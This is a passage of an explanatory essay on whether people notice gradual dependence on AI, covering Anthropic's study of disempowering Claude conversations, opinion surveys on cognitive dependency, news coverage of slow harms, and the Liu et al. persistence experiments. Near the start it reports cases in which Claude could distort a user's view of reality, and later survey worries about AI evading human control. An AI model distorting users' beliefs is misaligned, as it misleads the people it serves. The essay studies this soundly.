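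The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude could distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

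The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations the researchers considered potentially disempowering. This held even when a user had apparently taken on a false belief and acted on it, and most such users showed no sign of regret. But users gave low ratings when they had sent a message Claude had written, often to a partner or relative, and then wished they hadn't.

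The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear for the idea that slow harm goes unnoticed. People seemed to object to harm that had an immediate result and to be content with harm they couldn't see. But the researchers often identified the cases with an immediate result by the user's regret, so low ratings were almost bound to follow. Users who liked an answer may also have known that they were letting Claude decide and preferred it that way, a possibility that Sharma and colleagues raise.

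The study also can't show whether anyone became dependent gradually, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and didn't follow users over time. Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but that may be because different people were leaving ratings by the end, or because the same people had become more willing to talk about their troubles.

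The clerk would hardly appear in these figures. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The study also wouldn't count the clerk if a thousand pieces of good advice left her unable to decide about a deposit by herself, so long as no single conversation looked wrong. Its low rates are therefore weak evidence about how common ordinary deskilling is.

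Anthropic's employees studied their own company's product and used Claude models to classify the conversations. The main classifier came within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a "moderate" case "severe" would count as agreement. Anthropic did publish the awkward finding about users' ratings. It also acknowledges that AI companies' analyses often answer questions the companies chose themselves, and has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude.

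A more direct method is to ask people how AI has affected them and then check their answers. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, some of whom practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Those pupils solved more of the practice problems. In the exam, which they sat without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised with only their books and notes, but they didn't think they had learned any less.

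Experienced adults can be wrong as well. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 software developers. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and the trial didn't measure dependence. But if people can misjudge how a tool affected their speed on recent work, they may find it at least as hard to judge how it has affected their skills over several years.

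### Whether the weather is a good guide to AI

An April 2026 study of AI and persistence uses the same boiling-frog comparison as climate researchers, so it matters how far the climate findings apply to AI.

Speed is the most obvious difference. A standard based on conditions two to eight years earlier hides global warming because the climate changes little in that time, but it would hide much less of the clerk's decline. After five years of losing 1 per cent a month, she would be about 40 per cent below her average from two to eight years earlier, and about 31 per cent below her average from two to four years earlier. The 11 per cent in the table assumes a shorter memory than Moore and colleagues found.

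ChatGPT became available in November 2022, so many workers can still remember doing their jobs without anything like it. They are better placed to notice a loss than people whose climate has changed over a lifetime. This advantage will disappear as they retire or change jobs, and colleagues who started after the chatbot's release never had it. In an office where most clerks stay for two years, what staff consider normal could change almost as fast as the technology.

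Dependence on AI is easy to miss in ordinary life, but people can detect it by trying to work without AI. A clerk who uses a chatbot to write letters can close it, write one herself, and learn something about how dependent she is within the hour. Nobody can pause global warming to make a similar comparison. If the clerk never tries, though, she has less to go on than someone watching the weather, who at least feels the heat every summer.

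Taking an exam without the chatbot doesn't always show a pupil whether she depends on it, since she can blame a bad score on a hard exam. She needs to compare her score with an earlier one of her own or with those of pupils who never used the chatbot. Tests like those van de Sande and colleagues propose for doctors are therefore more useful than a general warning to be careful.

Better measurement helps only people who would act on the results. The Twitter users Moore and colleagues studied stayed miserable in extreme weather, but an individual can do little about the climate. Many people keep smoking even though they know exactly what it does. Competition can also stop a manager who knows her staff's abilities are declining from doing anything about it. Her staff might accept the evidence and still have the same number of letters to send that day.

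## What surveys find about fear of depending on AI

In the largest American survey to ask whether depending on AI worries people, more than half of respondents said it did. This doesn't show how many people depend on AI, though the two are easy to confuse. Respondents can say whether they are worried without ever having tested how well they write without AI, and some may worry without being dependent while others depend on AI without worrying.

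That survey is the first in the Public Record, a series that Anthropic (2026) started to learn what the general public thinks about AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Job losses were the most common worry, at 64 per cent. *Cognitive dependency*, which Anthropic describes as people becoming unable to think for themselves, came second at 56 per cent, and misinformation third at 52 per cent.

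Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic set a low threshold for "worried", counting every answer of 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher. The 56 per cent therefore includes both slightly uneasy and very frightened people, and the published figure doesn't show how many there are of each. But the same threshold applied to all 20 harms, and for 17 of them most people said they weren't worried. The second-place ranking is therefore better evidence of public concern than the 56 per cent alone.

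Anthropic sells a chatbot, so it has an interest in how people see the risks of using one. Its label "cognitive dependency" also describes an extreme outcome. Someone who expects AI to make her a slower writer, but not to stop her thinking for herself, might reasonably have said she wasn't worried. But the company did publish some unfavourable results, including that only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

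The Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57 per cent of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. When Pew asked these people to give their main reason in their own words, the most common answer, given by 27 per cent, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18 per cent mentioned false information, 17 per cent people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent crime and other malicious uses.

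About 15 per cent of American adults (27 per cent of 57 per cent) thought of this danger first. That is far fewer than 56 per cent, but the two figures are compatible, because many more people will agree that something on a list worries them than will think of it themselves.

### Who would miss AI if it disappeared

Anthropic also used a version of the removal test, asking people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Roughly a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with roughly a third of those who didn't worry about it. The table shows these fractions as people out of every 100.

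| | Would feel significant disruption | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about dependency | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| Not worried about dependency | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

About 26 people in 100 would feel significant disruption, and 15 of those 26 don't report being worried about depending on AI. That is more than half of the people who, by their own account, rely on it most. The fractions are approximate, but the result doesn't require much precision. If exactly a fifth of the worried expect disruption, the unworried are still the majority of those who expect it, as long as more than about 25 per cent of the unworried do.

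Anthropic concludes that dependency is "a mostly anticipatory fear", meaning that most people who fear it haven't experienced it. This fits what respondents said about themselves, since 45 of the 56 worried people expected no great disruption if AI disappeared. But some of them may have already seen dependence in others. In Anthropic's earlier interviews with 81,000 Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had witnessed cognitive atrophy firsthand, presumably in their students. Educators are also among the most worried people in the new survey. Some may be worried about dependence they already see in students, even if they would barely notice losing AI themselves.

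Another reason the fear looks anticipatory is that many Americans hardly use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 51 per cent never used a chatbot. The table shows that 26 in 100 people would feel significant disruption if they lost AI. If nearly all of them are among the 49 in 100 who use chatbots, they make up about half of chatbot users. This estimate is rough because the two surveys covered slightly different ages and months, and the question about losing AI covered AI in general, not just chatbots. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* calls dependency "widely feared, rarely felt", which is probably much truer of the whole population than of chatbot users.

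The removal question also has a problem, because disruption is different from cognitive dependency. A shopkeeper who uses AI to manage her stock might have a difficult week without it while thinking as clearly as ever. A student might expect no trouble without AI because he has never tried to write an essay alone. It is hard for people to predict how they would cope. The software developers in METR's trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster even on work they had just finished.

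People who think dependence is a serious danger could cite the 15 in 100 who would miss AI but don't worry about depending on it as evidence that dependence goes unnoticed. Sceptics could reply that people don't worry about depending on electricity either. To find out which interpretation is right, a pollster would need to ask this group whether they could still do the work themselves and whether they could tell when the AI is wrong.

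### Why daily users worry less

Among people who use AI every day at work, 46 per cent worry about dependency, compared with 62 per cent of those who never use it there. One possible explanation, which would suit an AI company, is that experience reduces worry. Anthropic suggests that hands-on use may ease fear of job losses by helping people build skills and showing them AI's limitations. The same could be true of dependency, since someone who corrects a chatbot's mistakes every day has good reason to believe that she is still thinking for herself.

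People who worry about depending on AI may avoid it for that reason. Surveys could test this by asking non-users why they don't use AI. Gottfried and colleagues gave non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and 60 per cent said a lack of interest was a major one. The other four were privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how to use chatbots and fear of being judged. The list did not include fear of losing a skill.

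The gap may also have little to do with dependency in particular. Among people who use AI daily at work, 54 per cent worry about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of people who don't use AI. The gap for dependency is the same size, 16 points. The roughly 6 per cent of Americans who use AI every day at work and in private worry less than the general public about every harm on the list. Anthropic thinks this is probably because early adopters have a different outlook.

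A smaller survey supports that explanation. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked 403 Americans about 16 concerns about AI, including plagiarism, autonomous weapons and AI relationships (Travis M., *Study Report*). People who worried about one tended to worry about the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. People's general feelings about AI may therefore strongly affect how much they worry about dependence.

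A more troubling possibility is that dependence itself reduces the worry. Daily users may have got used to a gradual change, or may prefer not to think badly of a habit they enjoy. The survey can't rule this out, because it has only one set of answers from each person. To test this, researchers would have to ask people about their worries before they started using AI, and again a year or two later.

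Comparisons between other groups also suggest that using AI does not simply reassure people. Young adults use it more than older ones, yet they are more pessimistic about how it will affect people's thinking. The Decoder reports that worry about dependency ranges from 61 per cent in education and in arts and design to 39 per cent in construction. Construction workers presumably use chatbots at work less than teachers do, so they should be among the most worried if unfamiliarity were the main cause of the fear. People may care more about losing the ability to think for themselves when their job depends on thinking or on teaching others to think.

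### What people expect AI to do to others

Many people expect AI to damage other people's thinking but not their own. In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues asked 5,023 adults whether AI would make people better or worse at three things (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). These Pew respondents also explained their fears in their own words.

| Ability | AI will make people worse | AI will make people better |
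|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% |

Kennedy and colleagues recruited people through random samples of home addresses. This is a sounder method than using an online panel that people choose to join, because it gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. However, their questions are only partly about dependence. For example, AI could make people less creative because they ask it for ideas, but also because cheap machine-made pictures leave fewer artists able to earn a living.

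In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users how chatbots affected them personally. Forty-three per cent said chatbots helped their creativity, and 22 per cent said chatbots hurt it. The figures were 61 and 9 per cent for productivity, and 58 and 10 per cent for how well informed they were. Most Americans expect AI to make people less creative, but chatbot users are about twice as likely to say it helps their own creativity as to say it hurts it.

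The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier question covered all adults and was about the future, while the later one covered only users and was about the present. "How creative you are" could also mean how creative someone is with the chatbot's help. Still, 22 per cent of users reported harm to their creativity, more than reported harm to any of the four other things Gottfried and colleagues asked about.

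In the Travis M. study, participants rated how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Forty-three per cent were more concerned about society, 2.4 per cent about themselves, and 54 per cent gave both the same rating. About a third expressed high concern about the effects on their own lives, and 55 per cent about the effects on society. Gottfried and colleagues report that Pew found a smaller gap among adults in general, with 40 per cent expecting AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31 per cent expecting a negative effect on themselves.

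Such a gap can be rational. If AI will put one worker in five out of a job, most workers are right to think that they will keep theirs and that society has a problem. But people also tend to believe that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the *third-person effect* in 1983. If something similar happens with AI, everyone in an office could worry about what chatbots are doing to their colleagues and keep using chatbots themselves. Respondents in both surveys gave their views on AI's effects in general, so the size of the gap for dependence specifically is still unclear.

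One news report suggests that some people fear depending on AI. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune about a survey led by the Wharton business school, which found that more young people were using AI despite a widespread belief that it makes users lazier and less intelligent.

### What young people expect

In the Pew survey of June 2025, 61 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58 per cent thought it would harm their ability to form relationships. Kennedy and colleagues found that only about four in ten people aged 65 and over agreed with each view.

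Gallup, an American polling company, and the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education, regularly survey young people. In their 2026 survey of people aged 14 to 29, 42 per cent said AI would do more harm than good to critical thinking, and 38 per cent said the same of creativity (Walton Family Foundation, 2026). In both cases, fewer people expected more good than harm. Young people had also become less convinced of AI's benefits. The share who agreed that AI helps people finish work faster fell ten percentage points in a year, to 56 per cent.

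In Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z*, which covers the 2025 survey, 49 per cent of young people expected AI to harm their critical thinking and 22 per cent expected it to help. The fall from 49 to 42 per cent in 2026 may not mean that young people are becoming less worried. The earlier report describes harm to respondents' own skills, while the later one does not specify whose critical thinking would be harmed. Opinion about creativity also moved the opposite way. In 2025 slightly more young people expected AI to help their creative thinking than to harm it, but in 2026 more expected harm.

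Gen Z's feelings about AI have become more negative. *Gallup: Gen Z growing more negative toward AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that 31 per cent said AI made them angry, up nine points in a year, while the share who found it exciting fell from 36 to 22 per cent. According to Gallup, even young people who use AI every day, who generally like it more than others do, have not become more positive about it. This suggests that using AI does not steadily reassure people, although the group of daily users changes somewhat from year to year.

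The most alarming figure comes from Schwartz, who reports that 74 per cent of school pupils thought it "very" or "somewhat" likely that AI designed to complete tasks quicker would make learning harder in future. The question mentions the tool's speed before raising a possible drawback, which may lead pupils to agree. Pupils who chose "somewhat" may have meant little more than that it could happen.

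Yet 52 per cent of students in the Walton Family Foundation survey said they would need to know how to use AI in further study, five points more than in 2025. Students can expect to need a tool even when they believe it may harm them.

### How the question shapes the answer

In a survey about work that ACC released in August 2026, respondents had to choose between two worries, becoming too dependent on AI and falling behind in adopting it, and 74 per cent chose dependence. The headline, however, compared dependence with job loss, which wasn't one of the options. In the Public Record, where people could report worrying about both dependence and job loss, job loss was eight points ahead.

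A forced choice also doesn't show how worried respondents are. A worker who isn't worried about falling behind might choose dependence only because it seemed the more reasonable answer, and she would count the same as a colleague who had been preoccupied with dependence for a month.

Surveys about emotional dependence appear to disagree for a similar reason. In August 2025, Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reported that two-thirds of 4,446 American adults worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions. Two months later, AI relationships ranked 15th out of 16 concerns in the Travis M. study, although the definition participants read mentioned "unhealthy dependence". The average answer was still above "somewhat concerned", and a very common worry can rank near the bottom of a list when people are worried about nearly everything on it.

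Fear of losing control of AI varies even more. In Pew's open question, 17 per cent of those who saw high risks, or about 10 per cent of all adults, gave it as their main reason. In Anthropic's list, an AI "going rogue" worried 27 per cent, which The Decoder notes was the lowest figure. By contrast, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

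| Source | Date of survey or report | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | Give their main reason for seeing high risks | About 10% of adults named control |
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | Rate their worry about each of 20 harms | 27% at least somewhat worried about rogue AI |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Say whether they worried that AI would act on its own to harm people | Most did |
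| Los Angeles Times | October 2026 | Rate how important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80% said extremely or very important |

Some of this increase may be real. The Los Angeles Times says the danger that AI could evade human control has become a more pressing concern, and that even the leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown. But the four questions differ too much to measure a trend. A voter may think a danger is very unlikely and still consider it extremely important for the government to guard against it. Pew's category also included people worried about slow regulation. One man in his sixties wrote that the technology would outpace society's ability to anticipate what it does, which is closer to a worry about gradual change than to a fear of rogue machines.

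*Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that voters asked to choose which worries them more lean towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control. That choice leaves out gradual dependence, unless voters count it as a way of losing control.

Surveys get steadier results when they ask about the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64 per cent think AI is developing too fast, and Gottfried and colleagues found 63 per cent in February. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May and clear majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents a few weeks later. The other answers varied more. In Pew's survey, 2 per cent thought progress was too slow and 16 per cent weren't sure, whereas in the Associated Press poll 8 per cent said too slow and almost nobody was undecided.

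Asking people whether AI is developing too fast is a poor substitute for asking whether they worry about depending on it. They may say "too fast" because of jobs, deepfakes or a data centre near their home. Someone can also worry about dependence without minding the speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told the Los Angeles Times that people will overuse AI and that it "can make people lazy", but that the speed of development doesn't really bother her.

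### Gradual loss of control and superintelligence

One of the 16 concerns in the Travis M. study is very close to gradual disempowerment. In it, automated systems control more and more of society, so humans have less agency and less say over the future. Participants ranked this concern seventh. Superintelligence, which the study defines as AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, came 13th.

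Participants ranked ceding control above superintelligence, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people feared only sudden and dramatic dangers. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the short definition of superintelligence calls it a "hypothetical scenario" and the definition of ceding control doesn't. The longer version also gives recommendations on YouTube and TikTok as examples of ceding control, and most participants will have seen those that day. They may have ranked it higher because it sounded likely, whatever they thought about its speed. The exact ranks also shouldn't carry much weight, because many neighbouring items were too close to separate statistically.

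Both items scored below misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which took the first three places. All three involve people using AI against other people. Anthropic noticed the same pattern in its own survey, where respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than rogue AI.

A bigger gap in the list is deskilling, since none of the 16 items is about losing the ability to think or work without AI. Clearer Thinking compiled the items by searching the internet for common concerns. Deskilling is also missing from the worries the study names as left out, such as the environmental impact of data centres. A month later, it came second on Anthropic's list. A survey can't measure a fear it leaves out, and a low or missing score in one poll may reflect the choice of items more than public opinion.

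To compare worry about gradual and sudden loss of control properly, a pollster could describe two futures in which people end up with equally little power, one where they lose it over thirty years and one where they lose it within a week. Half of the respondents would rate how much the first future worried them, and half would rate the second. Everyone would also estimate how likely their scenario was. If the gradual version still caused less worry after allowing for likelihood, that would be good evidence that people discount slow dangers because they are slow.

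### Whether a more vivid description changes the answer

Clearer Thinking tested whether describing a concern in more detail makes people more concerned about it. It randomly assigned 200 participants to read a one-sentence definition of each concern and 203 to read the definition plus a longer description with examples. The second group was 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that extra detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern, though a study this size could easily have missed a small effect.

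*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it, using a method that can distinguish the absence of an effect from a lack of evidence. One of the study's texts says that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version says that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

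The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, and then answered more questions. Some questions were about control, such as whether people might be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. They then calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another.

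On loss of control, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that human-like language made no difference, but the result for the texts about chatbot technology alone was inconclusive. Since all of this happened in one sitting, Hou and colleagues leave open whether such language affects people who encounter it every day for years.

The other 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The first change is convincing because they answered the same question both times. The questions on safety testing differed before and after, and always came in the same order, so the questions themselves could account for part of that change. Even in this group, the evidence of a change in views on loss of control was inconclusive. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk did raise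 people's estimates of what AI can do, so reading about danger evidently changes some opinions more readily than others.

Neither experiment measured fear of dependence, but together they suggest that poll results differ mainly because pollsters ask about different things, and much less because some use livelier language. Asking about job losses rather than falling behind, or offering a list of answers rather than a blank box, probably affects results more than writing that an AI "thinks".

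### Surveys outside the United States

Americans may not be typical. NASCUS's *ICYMI* (2026), a Pew summary reprinted by an association of credit union regulators, reports that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew polled. The question covered AI in general, so people in those countries could still worry about how AI affects their children's schoolwork.

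Job loss and cognitive dependency were also among the main fears of the 81,000 people in Anthropic's earlier interviews. They came from around the world, but all of them used Claude, so they can't represent the general public of any country. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record and extend it beyond the United States. If it keeps the removal question, later surveys will show whether the share of people who would miss AI without worrying about it grows from 15 in 100. It would also help to ask whether respondents had recently tried to do the same work without AI.

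## How the news reports gradual dependence

Editors can run a story about dependence when a new poll comes out, but gradual dependence itself gives them no event to report. If a letting agency clerk writes slightly worse letters this month than last month, no reporter will call her, and she would have little to say if one did.

The Norwegian peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge explained why newspapers overlook gradual change in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), an early study of *news values*. They listed twelve of these values, the qualities that make editors more likely to choose one event over another. The first is frequency, which is how long an event takes to unfold and make sense. A murder fits between two issues of a daily newspaper, but a dam takes years to build, so the papers ignore the work and report the opening ceremony.

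Galtung and Ruge thought bad news was more likely to be reported partly because it happens fast. Bringing up a child takes many years, while an accident can kill an adult in a moment. Deskilling is an exception, because a skill can take as long to fade as it took to learn. It is also ambiguous and usually happens to people who aren't famous. Fame is another of the twelve news values, which helps explain why Altman's vague unease about people living as AI directs made the news and the clerk's experience would not.

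Galtung and Ruge studied four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, so they didn't test anything like deskilling. Their theory also allows publications that come out less often to cover slower events. Carr's magazine essay about losing his concentration, for example, could cover years of his own life.

The literary scholar Rob Nixon described a related problem, which he called *slow violence*, in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). He meant "delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space", such as poisoning by toxic waste. An explosion provides pictures and a death toll, while pollution that kills as many people over twenty years may provide neither. Nixon wanted writers to find stories and images that would make such harm visible.

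Most of the victims Nixon describes are poor people who never chose the pollution, but the clerk likes her chatbot and chose to use it more, so "violence" is the wrong word for what happens to her. A newspaper would still have the same trouble illustrating her story as theirs, because a photograph of her losing a skill would just show her at work.

### Waiting for something to happen

Reporters therefore usually need a recent event, such as a lawsuit, to give them a reason to write about dependence now. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had fostered his psychological dependence. He had been talking to the chatbot for months, but those conversations became news only after he died and his parents sued.

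An outage can also bring dependence on AI into the news. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT failed for many users for more than ten hours, and technology sites such as TechRadar ran live blogs about it. An outage accidentally tests how people manage without the service, but it is usually too short to reveal much, and users who complain loudly may only be annoyed. A live blog can report when the service comes back, but not whether users could manage without it for a month, which would take a month to find out.

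Studies are easier to report because they come with a publication date, a university's name and a number. A February article in Fortune (2025) covered a survey in which workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. It repeated the researchers' warning that relying on AI for low-stakes work such as proofreading "might appear benign" but could do damage when the stakes are high. This warning closely resembles the argument about harmless steps. But the workers described their own thinking at one point in time, so the survey couldn't show that anyone's abilities had declined.

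A memorable name helps a risk get news coverage. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported on researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, who define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. This differs from dependence, because a worker with brain fry might welcome a week without the tool.

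### Ten minutes with a chatbot

In April 2026, Liu, Christian and colleagues published *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, the study that brought the boiling frog into the headlines. They recruited 1,222 Americans through Prolific for three randomised experiments. Two of the five researchers, Grace Liu and Rachit Dubey, had also worked on the study of frozen lakes.

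In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems that mostly got harder. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Wrong answers didn't reduce anyone's pay, and participants could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

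The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and some improvements. The third used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Its 201 participants answered five questions with or without AI and then three more without it.

The table shows the results for the last three questions, when the AI was no longer available. The final column is what remains after subtracting correct and skipped answers.

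| Experiment | Group | People analysed | Correct | Skipped | Tried but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | Had used AI | 185 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 1, fractions | No AI | 122 | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| 2, fractions | Had used AI | 308 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 2, fractions | No AI | 277 | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3, reading | Had used AI | 85 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| 3, reading | No AI | 83 | 89% | 1% | 10% |

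People who had used AI got fewer answers right in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant. Roughly half of each gap came from questions they skipped. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second (p = 0.24).

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But someone with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule and an attention check together removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. So the group without AI had lost many of its weakest members before the comparison began.

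In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to exclude 41 people from each group. The gap in correct answers fell from 16 percentage points to 6. The smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions because it comes from a larger and fairer comparison.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked the people with AI how they had used it. Sixty-one per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 per cent had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent hadn't used it. On the final problems, the people who had asked for answers got 65 per cent right and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 per cent right, about the same as people who never had AI, and skipped 5 per cent.

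The study doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Liu and colleagues warn that the pattern isn't necessarily causal. Participants who ignored the assistant got 89 per cent right, 12 points more than the group without AI, although neither group had used any. They were probably better at fractions or trying harder, even though the three easy problems at the start had shown no significant difference. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested in the task from the beginning.

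The experiments also leave open whether AI damaged an ability or took away a chance to practise. People without AI had just spent about ten minutes doing fractions and had seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. One of the three final problems had appeared earlier in the session. The people who copied answers missed most of this practice. That is a real loss for a pupil, because missing practice is how someone fails to acquire a skill, but it is much weaker evidence that an experienced clerk will lose a skill she already has.

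### From minutes to years

No session lasted much more than 15 minutes, and no participants came back the next day, so these experiments can't show whether the effect fades within hours or grows with each week of use.

The boiling frog comparison is therefore an extrapolation. Liu and colleagues write that if sustained use wears down motivation and persistence, the effects will build up over years and be hard to reverse by the time anyone sees them. They suggest that a person who gets answers in seconds comes to expect them that quickly, so working alone feels slower and harder than before, and she asks the AI again. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

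Elsewhere they are less careful and describe their results as cognitive evidence for a "gradual disempowerment" hypothesis, which is mostly about economies and states that stop needing people. Skipping a fraction problem is very different from that. An effect that a researcher can detect within ten minutes is also odd evidence for a danger that supposedly goes unnoticed for years.

A study described in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* comes closer to testing whether dependence builds up over time. It followed 67 people for four weeks while they judged whether news items were real. They were 21 per cent more accurate with a chatbot's help, but in the fourth week they did 15 percentage points worse on new items without it than they had before the study. About a quarter felt they were improving while their performance fell.

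The study is small, with about 50 news items, and the differences from people's earlier scores could have other explanations, such as harder items at the end. But a month of use with repeated tests of unaided skill comes much closer than a single session to the evidence needed to support the frog story.

### What the headlines made of it

Journalists often conflated the effect that the experiments measured after about ten minutes with the accompanying warning about what could happen over years.

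In *AI Use Appears to Have a "Boiling Frog" Effect on Human Cognition*, published on the technology news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré used a headline that suggests harm building over years. Her first paragraph instead described an effect within minutes, saying that leaning on AI can "rapidly" impair people's ability and willingness to persist. She explained further down that the frog comparison depended on what sustained use might do.

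The headline of Newswav's *AI use causing boiling frog effect on human brain, study warns*, a copy of an Independent story, went further and presented the gradual decline as already happening. The opening paragraph said only that AI "may be" eroding people's ability to make an effort to think.

By contrast, in the Fast Company article *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, Cramer (2026) emphasizes immediate harm. He opens with critics who say that AI's long-term effects are unknown, then writes that it could be dangerous "even in the short term". The researchers did test short-term effects, but "dangerous" is not a fair description of what they tested. The title also refers to brain performance, although the researchers measured answers to fraction and reading questions and did not measure anyone's brain.

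Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* was the least accurate summary. It said the researchers had found that ten minutes of AI made people "dependent" and led to "burnout" when they lost access. The experiments measured neither dependence nor burnout. Skipping one more fraction problem than one otherwise would, in a task that pays the same either way, isn't burnout. Engadget also mentioned "AI brain fry", so its writer may have mixed up the two studies. MobileSyrup likewise told readers that brief AI use can "fry your brain".

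By contrast, The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* named the type of use in its headline. The claim that such use can "erode" people's problem-solving ability still suggests that they lost a skill, when they may only have missed some practice. But the article explained the flaw in the first experiment and said that the difference in skipping wasn't significant in the second.

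The table compares the caveats in four of these articles.

| Article | Not yet peer-reviewed | Type of use mattered | Flaw in first experiment | Skipping result not significant in second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison Dupré, Futurism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engadget | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cramer, Fast Company | No | Yes | No | No |
| The Decoder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four reported that people who asked for hints did better. This caveat is the most useful to readers because they can act on it, but it also has the weakest evidence. Digital Trends' *This study made me rethink how I use AI* presented it as causal, saying that the damage came from "how people were using it" rather than from AI itself. Only The Decoder reported the two caveats that would have made the effect look smaller or less certain.

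Leaving out the flaw affected the numbers reported. Cramer wrote that the people who had used AI solved about 20 per cent fewer problems than the others. This is correct for the first experiment, where 57 per cent is about a fifth below 73 per cent. In the second, better experiment, the equivalent figure is about 8 per cent.

Some of the dramatic language came from the researchers themselves. They wrote that AI help comes at "a heavy cognitive cost" after about ten minutes, and they used the boiling frog comparison. A reporter who copied both was quoting the paper accurately. Liu was more cautious with journalists. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Independent, quoted her as saying that "It's not about AI making us 'dumber'" and that the size of the effect across different contexts needs more research.

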